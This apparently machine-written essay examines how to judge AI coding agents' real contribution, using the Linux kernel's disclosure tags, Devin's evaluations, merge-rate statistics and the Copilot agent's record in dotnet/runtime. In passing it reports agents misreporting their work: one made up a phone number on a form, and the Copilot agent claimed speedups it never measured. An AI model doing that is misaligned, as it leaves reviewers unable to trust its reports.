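Early in 2026 the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, began to require a line in this format for patches (proposed commits, which kernel developers send by email) made with AI help:

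`Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]`

By July, kernel developer Jeff Layton wanted to remove the rule. He argued that not everyone followed it, that it gave AI companies free advertising, and that it wasn't clear why the project was collecting the information. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, put a milder proposal to other maintainers, which would have replaced the agent and model with "LLM". Corbet mentioned that at least one maintainer was already removing the tags before applying patches. In Chehab (2026), *Re*, Theodore Ts'o supported making the model name optional because some developers might be using products that aren't public yet. In another reply on the kernel's mailing list, a participant pointed out that nobody could enforce the rule, because a contributor can deny having used a model and even obvious signs don't prove that one was used.

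The tag also covered very different kinds of help. One contributor had quoted a model's concerns in a commit description, but none of the commit's code was generated, which raised the question of whether the commit needed a tag. The contributor saw a big difference between using AI to find a possible problem and having it create new code. Konstantin Ryabitsev, replying to Corbet, had an agent write `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]` instead, which at least separates some of the roles.

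Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) reports that the kernel's senior maintainers agreed on 8 October to drop the disclosure requirement. Sasha Levin, who wrote the patch to remove it, had counted 18,533 commits in the upcoming Linux 7.3, excluding merges. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% carried the tag, though developers believe that AI use is much more common. So at least roughly 1,850 commits had AI help, but the number containing AI-written code could be lower, since some of the tags may refer to a review or a bug report.

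In early November 2026, the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* had no section on attribution. It requires a person to review all generated code, sign off on it and take full responsibility for it, and forbids agents to add the sign-off. Maintainers still want contributors to use the cover letter, the email that introduces a series of patches, to explain how a patch was made. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) objects that when serious defects are found, it will be hard to tell whether they came from generated code.

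The change makes sense for kernel maintainers, who mainly need to know that someone understands the code and will answer for it. But it hurts outsiders who want to know what models can do, because the commit history will no longer contain even an incomplete count. A ban can also discourage disclosure. Under llama.cpp's rule against predominantly AI-generated pull requests, contributors have a reason to leave out how much the model did, because describing it honestly may get the pull request rejected.

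### What a line count hides

Even an honest count of lines leaves out four things that people do: choosing the task, writing the specification and tests, steering the model between attempts, and repairing the result. In October 2026, for example, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, published a series of patches to speed up the kernel when many threads read the same file. According to his commit message, Claude Code wrote the code and test programs, reviewed the work and drafted the message.

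People, not the model, found the problem. Rudra (2026) notes in *Linus Torvalds Says He Likes Using AI* that Matthew Wilcox had raised it in 2024 after a customer ran into it, and that several developers had since tried to solve it. Torvalds directed the work and ran the measurements, in which eight threads on his laptop went from about 10 million reads a second to between 30 and 33 million. Other developers then reviewed the patches and found a race condition, a fault that appears only when threads act in a certain order. Torvalds handed further development to Kiryl Shutsemau, who had worked on the same bottleneck before. The model may well have written nearly every line, but it was helped by people who knew this part of the kernel unusually well.

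Sometimes most of the work on a fix produces no code, so an outsider can learn almost nothing about who solved the problem from who wrote the code. In August, Torvalds used AI to track down a bug in a graphics driver. The fix was one line long, but Prakash (2026), in *Linux Creator Linus Torvalds Just Used AI to Fix a Kernel Bug*, reports that finding it took 18 boots of the machine.

In a hypothetical example, a developer wants an online shop's sales report to load faster. The merged change has 500 lines, and the model wrote 495 of them, or 99%.

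| Decision | Made by |
|---|---|
| Work on the sales report and not on something else | Person |
| Keep every total correct to the cent | Person |
| Test with last year's orders, including refunds | Person |
| Store running totals instead of recalculating them | Model |
| Update the totals whenever an order changes | Model |
| Divide the code into three functions | Model |
| Reject the first version, which counted refunds twice | Person |
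| Allow figures to be up to five minutes old | Person |
| Correct how days are split between time zones (5 lines) | Person |
| Merge | Person |

The model made three of these ten decisions. The exact share means little, because the model also made hundreds of smaller choices, like names and loops, and one could divide the larger ones differently. The 99% would be the same if the developer had only typed "make the sales report faster" and the agent had measured the delay, written the tests and found the refund error by itself. That would be much stronger evidence of what the model can do, but an outsider can tell the two cases apart only from a description of the process.

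Reviewers also contribute in this way. Farrag found that 6.5% of the review comments on agent pull requests named existing code outside the change, and probably missed many more such comments. In one comment, a reviewer told the contributor that another function already in the project was the more common choice. If the agent then writes the corrected lines, counting lines would credit the agent with the reviewer's knowledge.

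### Model, tools and instructions

Saying "the model wrote it" also leaves out which version was used and how it was set up. The version matters, because Carlini got widely different results when he gave the compiler task to several Claude models. The setup can matter just as much. Sumner's first full run on Bun failed almost at once, which would have led an outsider to underestimate the model, but the same approach worked after he changed how the instances shared the repository.

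Repositories can also contain instructions, in files such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md` that agents read before they begin. These files typically explain the project's conventions and structure. Their effect is unpredictable. According to research that Farrag reviews, they barely change success on benchmarks, and merge rates rose in some projects and fell in others after the projects added such a file. A result therefore describes a particular model version working with particular tools and instructions. It is hard to repeat if the report omits these details, and the kernel's shorter tag, "LLM", would have omitted most of them.

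### Two company-wide figures

Companies publish shares of this kind for all their code. Anthropic stated in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September 2026 (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, 2026). Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). These figures don't show that Anthropic's engineers do less of the work than Google's, because code written by a model may still have needed a human to steer it.

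Anthropic's figure is about who produced the code, while Google's is about whether a person took part in a change. If a model wrote 95 of every 100 lines at a company, and a person gave directions on 88 of every 100 changes, the company could publish either number. AI also wrote most of Google's production code. Google's figure is closer to a measure of independence, but a rough one, since a single sentence of guidance and a week of rewriting can both count as human involvement.

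Anthropic has published a measure closer to Google's. In September 2026, it used ratings by its own models to estimate that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision. That share is far below 90%, roughly as one would expect if writing code is only part of the job.

A model can also raise its share of code by adding more code, without taking over anything that people used to write. According to the filing, daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times its 2024 level. If it were exactly 45 times, and Claude's share exactly 90%, the remaining 10% would be 4.5 times everything an engineer contributed in 2024. People are probably not typing that much more than before, so either Claude's share is well above 90%, the rest includes other automatically produced code, or the two figures count code differently.

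### The blurred human baseline

Studies of agent pull requests often compare them with "human" ones, but "human" usually means only that a pull request has no visible AI marker, so the group can include work done with undeclared AI help. Farrag acknowledges this, describing the human group as strictly the one "without detected agent markers".

Suppose AI-written changes fail at a rate $a$ and human-written ones at a rate $h$, and that a share $u$ of the unmarked changes are really AI-written. If marked and unmarked AI-written changes fail equally often, the gap that a study observes is

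$$a - \big[(1-u)\,h + u\,a\big] = (1-u)(a-h)$$

so it is smaller than the true gap. To put numbers on it, imagine a project where AI wrote 40% of the changes but only 10% carry a marker. The other 30% then make up a third of the unmarked changes. With true failure rates of 20% for AI and 10% for people, the supposedly human group would fail 13.3% of the time, and the gap would shrink from 10 percentage points to 6.7. As undeclared use grew it would shrink further, and the models would seem to be catching up with people even if neither had improved.

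The assumption of equal failure rates may well be wrong. Kashif and colleagues' survey suggests that developers leave out the label partly because they have reworked the code, and reworked code could be better than what either the model or the person would have written alone. In that case, the undeclared changes would make the human group look better than it is and could widen the gap. Researchers can avoid this problem by using changes from before coding models existed as the baseline, but then the tasks, reviewers and standards also differ.

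## What can be inferred from an example that someone chose to show?

Even when an outsider knows exactly what the model contributed to a pull request and the code works, the outsider saw it because someone decided to show it. ngxson published his llama.cpp change because it had succeeded. If DeepSeek-R1 had produced nothing usable that Sunday, probably nobody else would have known about the attempt.

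One success is enough to prove that something is possible. R1's success in January 2025 proved that a language model could write working SIMD code for a browser. But the proof holds only for the conditions of the attempt. R1 had worked examples in its prompts and a person who tested every answer, so its success didn't prove that it could do the job alone. Similarly, one failure proves that a model doesn't always succeed, but not that it never will.

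One success gives little information about how often a model succeeds unless the reader knows how many attempts it was chosen from, including failed and unpublished ones.

"How often a model succeeds" can also mean two things. A model with an average success rate of 70% might solve the same 70% of tasks every time and never solve the rest, or it might have a 70% chance on each task. Over five runs, the first model would solve 70% of the tasks every time, but the second only 17% ($0.7^5$). A video of a single run can't show which kind of model produced it. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) separates the two by running each task several times and sorting tasks into those that the agent solves on every run, on some runs or on none. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats consistent results across runs as one part of reliability, along with consistent costs.

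### Sixty hidden attempts

If a model succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

Someone who makes 60 attempts ($N = 60$) with a model that fails 19 times out of 20 ($p = 0.05$) has a 95% chance of getting at least one success to show.

The table compares that model with one that succeeds 70% of the time. In each row, someone makes a number of attempts and, if any succeed, shows one of them. The last column gives the strength of the evidence for the better model, which is the 70% model's chance of at least one success divided by the other model's.

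| Attempts | 5% model has a success | 70% model has a success | Evidence for the 70% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 70% | 14 to 1 |
| 5 | 23% | 99.8% | 4.4 to 1 |
| 10 | 40% | Over 99.9% | 2.5 to 1 |
| 20 | 64% | Over 99.9% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 60 | 95% | Over 99.9% | 1.05 to 1 |

A reader who starts out undecided between the two models should be 93% confident in the better one after a success in a single attempt announced beforehand, but only 51% confident after a success picked from 60 hidden attempts.

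The 60 attempts could also come from 60 developers who each try a new model once. If only the one who succeeds posts about it, the arithmetic is the same, even though everyone has been honest. Asking that developer about failed attempts wouldn't help, because they had none. This is probably the more common situation, since many people try a new model in its first week and people mostly share the striking results on social media.

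The same true statement can support opposite conclusions, depending on how the speaker chose it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* describes a coin that lands on one side two-thirds of the time, but we don't know which side. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. A follow-up by another writer, *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, gives the odds. If the speaker picked those three flips in advance, the report favours a bias towards heads by 8 to 1. If the speaker reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the report favours a bias towards tails by 16 to 1. Yudkowsky also warns against using selection as an excuse to ignore any evidence one dislikes. A sceptic makes that mistake by calling every demonstration cherry-picked without estimating how many attempts it may have taken.

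Picking the best attempt can also be a sensible way to work. If a test suite reliably identifies correct answers, a developer can run a model that succeeds on 5% of attempts until one passes, which takes 20 attempts on average. The number of attempts then matters mainly because it affects the cost. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) accordingly recommends reporting success per dollar, or over many tries, alongside a best case. If a person has to check each attempt, however, they have to read 19 failures on average for every success.

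### Devin: from a video to twenty tasks

Cognition, an AI company, launched the coding agent Devin in March 2024. A promotional video appeared to show Devin completing a paid job from Upwork, a freelance marketplace. According to TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks*, the developer Carl Brown objected that Devin had not done the advertised job and had spent its time fixing errors in its own code. The person who had posted the job later supported him. If they are right, the video did not prove that Devin could do even this one job. Cognition also published a success rate, reporting that Devin resolved 13.86% of the issues in SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues.

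Three people at the research lab Answer.AI then spent a month giving Devin work of their own. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025) lists all 20 tasks, and its totals match the list.

| Kind of task | Success | Failure | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a new project | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Research | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Analyse existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Modify an existing project | 0 | 5 | 0 |
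| Total | 3 | 14 | 3 |

Devin succeeded at its first two tasks, which were copying data from the note-taking service Notion into a Google spreadsheet and building a planet tracker. If the team had published then, readers would have seen two successes out of two. Only one of the other 18 tasks succeeded. If the three successes had fallen at random among the 20 tasks, there would have been a 1.6% chance that the first two both succeeded, so the early tasks were probably easier. People naturally try a new tool on something simple first, so a review written at that stage will tend to be too favourable.

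Some of the verdicts could have been different. The research success was notes on building a Discord bot, with code that was not fully correct. One inconclusive task was impossible because the hosting service Railway didn't support what the team wanted, and Devin spent over a day on it without detecting this. Three of the five failures on existing projects involved nbdev, a tool for writing Python projects in notebooks that Answer.AI relies on. These failures partly overlap, and a team that didn't use nbdev might have had better results.

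Twenty tasks also leave a wide margin of error. The usual formula gives 15% plus or minus 16 points, an impossible range because it starts below zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such formulas for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. An exact calculation puts the true rate between 3% and 38%. That range is still narrow enough to contradict the impression left by the video. An agent that succeeded on half of such tasks would complete three or fewer out of 20 only about once in 780 trials. The published 13.86% was a much better guide than the video to what the team would experience, although such a close match is partly luck.

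An engineer at Liquid AI, another AI company, had a similar experience in December 2024. *Testing Devin* (2024) reports that ten tasks cost $212 and produced one full success, on the simplest task, and one partial success. Yet four months later, according to *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025), the engineer was paying $500 a month to use Devin on personal projects, while still complaining that it failed as soon as tasks became slightly more complex. An agent's usefulness therefore depends on how much a success is worth and how quickly someone can recognise and discard a failure, as well as on its success rate.

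### Failures make good stories too

Husain and colleagues published every attempt, but much of the coverage reported only the failures. TweakTown reported in its headline that Devin "fails 85%" of its tasks, counting the three inconclusive results as failures, while the team's own figure was 70%. Tangermann, in *Blame Devin*, gives the counts correctly but calls the agent "astonishingly bad at its job". Readers who saw only such headlines would have learned as little about Devin's usual performance as those who saw only the Upwork video. The mocked pull requests from Microsoft's dotnet/runtime repository also became famous because they were embarrassing; the next section covers their full record.

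A good agent will still make plenty of ridiculous mistakes if enough people use it. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* points out that a coin that lands heads 99% of the time still gives about 100 tails in 10,000 flips. Amplifying's *Devin* (2026), a page from a site that tracks coding agents, counts 83,590 public pull requests by Devin over eight weeks in the late summer and autumn of 2026, of which 24,768 were not merged. If only one in a thousand of the unmerged pull requests was ridiculous, there would be about 25 examples, or three a week, and someone who collected them could make the agent look hopeless without inventing anything.

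### How Devin has done since

Later counts of Devin's pull requests give figures much higher than 15%, but they vary widely. Cognition's *Devin's 2025 Performance Review* (2025) reports that the share merged roughly doubled in a year, from 34%. Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, studied pull requests that had at least one comment or review from someone other than their creator. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, looked only at popular Python projects. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) included still-open pull requests in its total, which lowers the rate. Amplifying (2026) also made an earlier count in the summer.

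| Source | What it counted | Share merged |
|---|---|---|
| Pinna and colleagues | 2,252 from December 2024 to July 2025 | 61.6% |
| *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* | Public, including those still open | 53.8% |
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | 1,355 in 50 repositories, to November 2025 | 37.8% |
| Cognition | Its own figure for 2025 | 67% |
| Amplifying, earlier count | 63,599 from 22 June to 16 August 2026 | 60.3% |
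| Amplifying, later count | 83,590 from 24 August to 18 October 2026 | 70.4% |

Even when the total number of pull requests is known, the rate depends heavily on which ones a study includes. Amplifying's rate rose by ten percentage points in two months. In the later count, 86.9% of the merged pull requests had no GitHub review record, so in many cases the person who merged the work may also have requested it.

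Devin's rates of 15% and 70% come from differently chosen tasks, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much the agent improved. Answer.AI's team was looking for the agent's limits, while someone who uses it every day learns which tasks to give it. Cognition recommends tasks with clear requirements and checkable results that would take a junior engineer four to eight hours. Choosing tasks better raises the merge rate even if the agent stays the same. Pinna and colleagues do have some evidence that the agent itself improved. Devin's acceptance rate rose from about 60% to 80% over 32 weeks, even though the share of new features, which maintainers accept less often than documentation, grew by almost ten percentage points.

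Fixed sets of tasks avoid this problem, because users can't steer easy work to the agent. The one closest to the Upwork video is the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects, not all of them software, and compares the results with a professional's work. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that the best agent, using Claude Fable 5, fully automated 15.8% of the projects, up from a best of 2.5% when the index launched less than a year earlier.

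### Why single cases are still useful

The best argument for demonstrations is that they show new abilities early. Kapoor and colleagues defend what they call open-world evaluations, in which researchers give an agent one long, realistic task and study closely what it does. Carlini's C compiler is one of their examples. Benchmarks need tasks that a program can grade and that researchers can afford to run hundreds of times, which rules out a $20,000 experiment. Benchmarks may also understate an agent's ability because a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out bots) blocked it, whereas a person watching a single run can clear the obstacle and report doing so. A benchmark measures average performance, but someone preparing for what agents will soon do routinely also needs to know what they can do at their best.

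People can also examine a single case in far more detail. Kapoor and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write a simple breathing-exercise app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Writing and submitting it took about 45 minutes and $25, and Apple approved it ten days later. A person had to step in five times, only once through the agent's fault. A benchmark would have recorded a success, but the logs showed that the agent had made up a phone number for Apple's form, and the finished app had a sound switch that did nothing. Similarly, camel-cdr found the buffer overflow in ngxson's code by reading one pull request closely, and a merge rate across thousands would not have revealed it.

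A third argument is that some tasks are too hard for selection to explain a success. Suppose a weak model had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a working C compiler. Sixty attempts, with the failures hidden, would raise its chance of at least one success to only 0.006%, while a model with a 5% chance per attempt would reach 95%. A success would therefore favor the second model by about 16,000 to 1. We can conclude that Opus 4.6 has some real ability to write compilers without knowing how many attempts Carlini made. The price of an attempt also limits how many failures someone is likely to have hidden. Sixty runs of the Bun port would cost almost $10 million at list prices, but an evening of prompts on a free chat site costs nothing. Neither point shows whether the model would succeed 5% or 70% of the time on a similar job, a limit that Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge.

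A selected example can still be informative. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen proved in *Strategic Sample Selection* (2021) that the best results from a larger pool can be more or less informative than the same number of random ones, depending on how the results are distributed. If each result is simply a success or a failure, the best of 60 is nearly always a success, so readers learn almost nothing from it about the model. But if results are graded, for example by how fast the code runs, readers who know the size of the pool can still use the best one to tell a good model from a poor one.

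### What a fairer sample would look like

A test of an agent's success rate should use tasks chosen before anyone runs the agent. Cognition's own benchmark, FrontierCode, is a good example. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 open-source maintainers prepared the first version's 150 tasks from their own repositories, spent over 40 hours on each, and decided beforehand which faults would make them refuse a change.

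The choice of tasks still matters a lot. On FrontierCode 1.1, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% and Gemini 4 Argon 47.5%. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which has harder tasks, reports 45.5% and 26.3%. The change of tasks widened the gap from 7 points to 19. Each score is an average of graded results, with zero for any solution that has a disqualifying fault, so at least that share of solutions had no such fault. Fixed tasks also become less informative over time, because developers can train models on similar ones. A fair sample therefore needs new tasks, ideally from work that maintainers want done.

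The experimenters should then publish every attempt and decide in advance how to count unclear cases. Answer.AI's success rate would have been 18% if it had excluded its three inconclusive tasks from the count, and 30% if it had counted them as successes. Kapoor and colleagues rightly recommend dry runs to find faults in the setup, but the experimenters have to report those runs too, or they become hidden attempts. The experimenters also have to report every time a person steps in.

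Reviewers should judge the changes without knowing who or what wrote them, as maintainers did in a study by the evaluation group METR that a later section covers. They should also judge human changes mixed in with the agent's, because how good a 60% merge rate is for an agent depends on whether maintainers would merge 65% or 95% of a person's changes. A missing AI label is weak evidence that a person wrote a change, so the organisers would have to commission the human changes or watch people write them. After several months, someone should check which changes the projects had to repair or revert (undo with a later change).

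### How many pull requests are enough?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula for the uncertainty of a success rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent cases. The 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

It is largest when $p$ is one half. To estimate a merge rate within 10 points in that case, a study needs

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.25}{0.1^2} \approx 96$$

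pull requests. Halving the margin to 5 points takes four times as many, about 384.

But this assumes that the pull requests are independent, and those from one repository usually aren't. They share maintainers, tests and conventions, so if one gets merged, the next is more likely to be merged too. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, applies to AI evaluation. With $m$ pull requests from each repository and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, it is

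$$1+\rho(m-1)$$

If a sample has 100 pull requests, ten from each of ten repositories, and the correlation between results from the same repository is 0.2, the design effect is $1 + 0.2 \times 9 = 2.8$. The sample then gives only as much information as $100/2.8$, or about 36, independent pull requests, and the margin of error grows from 10 percentage points to 16.

Collecting more pull requests from the same ten repositories helps little. With this correlation, ten repositories give no more information than $10/0.2 = 50$ independent pull requests, even if each provides thousands, so the margin of error can't fall below about 14 points. To get back to 10 points, a study could take ten pull requests from each of 27 repositories, or one from each of 96. *GYROval* also cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups, because the standard corrections for clustering tend to understate the error with fewer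 groups.

These corrections can be large. Miller found that clustering made the error on one popular reading test three times as large as the simple formula suggested. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' figure for Devin is based on 1,355 pull requests, which would give a margin of 2.6 points if they were independent. But they come from only 50 repositories, an average of about 27 each, and a correlation of 0.2 between pull requests in the same repository would widen the margin to at least 6.4 points. Pinna and colleagues acknowledge that their significance tests ignore clustering. Even the wider margin probably doesn't explain the 24-point gap between the two studies' rates for Devin, so most of it must come from the kinds of projects and pull requests they included.

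Comparing an agent with people takes more data than measuring the agent alone, because both rates are uncertain. Measuring the difference to within 10 percentage points requires about 192 independent changes from each side. Miller recommends giving both sides the same tasks, which removes some of the variation due to difficulty. If the two sides' results correlate at 0.5 across tasks, about 96 tasks are enough, provided each comes from a different repository.

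## What does the complete record of one project show?

Few projects publish every attempt they make with a coding agent, but dotnet/runtime does. It is the repository behind .NET, Microsoft's free platform for building and running programs. It holds about 14 million lines of code, including the standard libraries and the code that manages a program's memory, and most of Microsoft's services depend on it. Its maintainers began giving work to GitHub's Copilot coding agent in May 2025. Ten months later, Stephen Toub, a Microsoft engineer who works on .NET, counted every pull request the agent had opened in *Ten Months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime* (Microsoft, 2026).

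The agent runs on GitHub's servers. Someone assigns it an issue (a recorded bug or request) or types an instruction, and the agent works in the background. When it finishes, it opens a pull request and asks that person for a review, according to GitHub's *Network configuration changes for Copilot coding agent* (2026). In dotnet/runtime, only people with maintainer rights could start it. Toub's figures cover 19 May 2025 to 22 March 2026. The merge rate divides the number of merged pull requests by the number merged or closed, leaving out those still open.

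| Opened by | Pull requests | Merged | Closed | Still open | Merge rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft staff | 3,082 | 2,556 | 377 | 149 | 87.1% |
| Outside contributors | 1,411 | 1,029 | 262 | 120 | 79.7% |
| Copilot coding agent | 878 | 535 | 253 | 90 | 67.9% |
| Other bots | 810 | 666 | 109 | 35 | 85.9% |

When GitHub launched the agent, an employee called timrogers wrote in the online discussion *GitHub Copilot Coding Agent* that the company had already merged almost 1,000 of the agent's pull requests, but did not say how many were not merged. At dotnet/runtime's merge rate, there would be about 470 pull requests closed without being merged for 1,000 merged. At a merge rate of 30%, there would be over 2,300.

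### The mocked first month

The project enabled the agent on the day GitHub announced it. That week, at Microsoft's annual developer conference, presenters demonstrated it live on an imaginary website project. Gergely Orosz, who was there, found the demonstration real but too simple and well rehearsed. In *Microsoft is dogfooding AI dev tools' future* (2025), he credited the company for also trying the agent in public on .NET, where it was performing poorly.

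In May the agent opened 24 pull requests, and ten (41.7%) eventually merged. Commenters on Hacker News and Reddit mocked the others. LeadDev's *Is GitHub's coding agent your newest junior dev?* (2025) follows one of them closely. .NET's code for regular expressions (patterns used to search text) crashed on a certain pattern because it read past the end of the text. The agent added a check that stopped the code at the end, without finding out why it had read too far. Toub asked the agent to look for the cause, then to fix the tests it had added. He closed the pull request because the agent could not reach the packages it needed to build and test anything. Another pull request, about Unicode on iOS, drew over a hundred comments, many of them hostile, before the conversation was locked. Some onlookers thought Microsoft was forcing its engineers to use the agent, which Toub denied.

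The missing packages affected everything the agent did that month. By default it works behind a firewall that blocks most of the internet, which nobody on the team had known. The team also hadn't written down how to build dotnet/runtime, a process that takes more than 20 minutes and has dozens of options. So the agent was proposing code it had never compiled. DeepSeek-R1 had also written code without compiling it, but ngxson tested that code before anyone else saw it, while the agent's errors in dotnet/runtime were public.

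The team then opened the firewall to the package servers, added setup steps and wrote a file of instructions with the build commands. The merge rate was 38.1% for pull requests from before the first of these changes and 69% for later ones.

### Setup, model or choice of tasks?

Toub gives these two rates without counts, but his other tables show that the counts must be 8 of 21 before and 527 of 767 after. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap, but its true size is uncertain because eight successes in 21 are compatible with any underlying rate from 18% to 62%. His monthly figures, grouped here into longer periods, show that the rate did not simply jump to 69% and stay there.

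| Period | Opened | Merge rate |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 24 | 41.7% |
| June–July | 36 | 69.4% |
| August–October | 138 | 59.6% |
| November–December | 162 | 70.9% |
| January–March 2026 | 518 | 70.7% |

People who concluded in May that the agent could not write code for .NET had been watching it work without a compiler. They saw how it performed in an unprepared repository, which is useful to anyone about to try an agent in one but is little evidence of what the model can do. People who mocked the agent did notice one fault that remained after the repairs: it does what it is asked and stops. In early 2026 it correctly fixed a bug in how .NET decodes Base64, a way of writing binary data as text, but it did not look for variants of the bug. The developer who had reported the bug then found some. Toub also asked the agent to bring the tests for one library as close as possible to covering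 100% of the code. Coverage reached 71.8%, then 75.1% after four more requests.

The jump between May and June is also hard to attribute entirely to better models, because the rate was as high in June and July as it was the following winter, after several model upgrades. Toub's figures are not enough to support his conclusion that preparation matters more than the model. The June and July rate is based on 36 pull requests. The combined rate for the next three months fell to just under 60%, even though the firewall was open and the instructions were in place, and it recovered around the time newer models arrived. Mario Rodriguez, GitHub's chief product officer, told Turing Post that the turning point came in December 2025, when models became good enough to take on larger tasks without constant correction.

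A merge rate could also stay level while the models improve, if engineers trust the agent more and give it harder work. The December and January figures would be consistent with this: the number of agent pull requests more than doubled, from 87 to 182, and the merge rate hardly changed. Toub also writes that newer models made the agent usable for a broader range of tasks. Separating the causes would require running the same issues again with old and new models, each with and without the instructions. Nobody on the team reports having done this.

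The preparation kept growing. By March 2026 the repository had eight "skills", packages of instructions for particular jobs such as measuring speed or analysing failed builds. The code review skill, published by dotnet/runtime, condenses more than 43,000 comments that maintainers had written on over 6,600 pull requests, an archive that a young project would not have.

### Why 67.9% and 87.1% don't compare ability

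Toub warns that agent and human pull requests are different populations. The engineers kept the work that needed judgement and gave the agent smaller, better-defined tasks, learning over the ten months which ones suited it. This selection raises the agent's rate. An agent as capable as the staff should have beaten their 87.1% on such tasks, so if task selection were the only bias, the true gap would be wider than the 19 points in the table.

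Other differences lower the agent's rate. An engineer usually doesn't open a pull request for an idea that turned out to be useless, whereas the agent's attempts are public from the start. In 59 pull requests the agent changed no lines, typically because someone had dropped the task or the problem was already fixed. Of these, 56 had closed and none had merged. Without them the agent's rate is 73.1%.

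Some closed pull requests were useful too. Toub had the agent write several hundred lines for a new way of searching text, measured the result, and decided it was not worth adding. Another time he asked for a change that would make certain regular expressions invalid. When he saw which tests the agent had to alter, he realised the existing behaviour was deliberate and closed both the pull request and the issue.

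He then had a model, Claude Opus 4.6, sort all 253 closed pull requests by reason:

| Reason for closing | Number |
|---|---|
| Draft expired or abandoned | 112 |
| Wrong approach | 41 |
| Replaced by another pull request | 32 |
| Design rejected | 20 |
| Useful exploration | 20 |
| Too complex for the agent | 10 |
| Build or test system problems | 7 |
| Already fixed | 6 |
| Duplicate | 5 |

From this Toub calculates that 73.7% of the decided pull requests delivered something of value, and that only 41, or 5%, took the wrong approach. GitHub closes a draft in this repository after 30 days without activity, and Toub attributes the 112 expired drafts to poor backlog management, since the agent had delivered and nobody had reviewed the work. The 5% is probably too low, because some of those drafts may have expired after the person who requested them decided the work was not worth continuing.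 Excluding all 112 would raise the merge rate to 79%, but a fair comparison with human pull requests would have to exclude the abandoned ones there too, and nobody has separated those out.

As an earlier section described, the "human" side of the comparison includes work done with AI help. Toub says, based on conversations with his colleagues, that by March 2026 only a minority of the project's pull requests involved no significant AI help. He says most of his own involved it. The table therefore largely compares work that engineers left to an agent in the cloud with work they did at their own machines, often with another AI tool.

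### Which tasks merged

| Task | Opened | Merge rate |
|---|---|---|
| Removal and cleanup | 77 | 84.7% |
| Testing | 99 | 75.6% |
| Refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) | 86 | 69.7% |
| Bug fixes | 317 | 69.4% |
| Documentation | 52 | 68.1% |
| Updates and upgrades | 44 | 67.4% |
| New features | 131 | 64.5% |
| Performance | 46 | 54.5% |
| Other | 26 | 11.5% |

Cleanup ranks highest, and the person asking for it can say exactly what the finished change should look like. Most of the categories in the middle are too close together to rank. Performance work is well below the rest, but with only 46 cases, its margin of error is about 15 points either way.

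The agent's trouble with performance work was mostly measurement. It could write complicated SIMD code, like that in the llama.cpp change, when an engineer told it exactly what to do. But it would report that a change doubled the speed without having timed anything, much as DeepSeek had predicted gains for code that turned out to be wrong. The team accepts no performance change without measurements, whoever wrote it. In early 2026 the team taught the agent to call EgorBot, an existing program that runs speed tests on dedicated machines. In one case the results were disappointing, and the agent worked out why and tried another approach. The pull request was still closed, but the engineers didn't have to run the tests themselves.

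Size matters less than one might expect:

| Lines changed | Merge rate | Merged | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 80% | 128 | 32 |
| 11–50 | 77% | 150 | 45 |
| 51–100 | 75% | 78 | 26 |
| 101–500 | 64% | 126 | 71 |
| 501–1,000 | 68% | 30 | 14 |
| Over 1,000 | 72% | 23 | 9 |

The merge rate may not recover for the largest changes, since 23 merged out of 32 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to 85%. Toub suggests that it recovers because these changes tend to be mechanical, such as an update to a new version of Unicode. That explanation is plausible and fits the cleanup figures.

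Line counts also make the agent's contribution look larger than its effect on the product. Its merged pull requests added over 95,000 lines, but only about 28,000 went into .NET itself. Test code made up 65.7% of the added lines, compared with 49.9% in a sample of merged human pull requests. Toub acknowledges that the agent sometimes wrote tests that treated existing wrong behaviour as correct, so a later fix would look like a fault.

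### Commits from people

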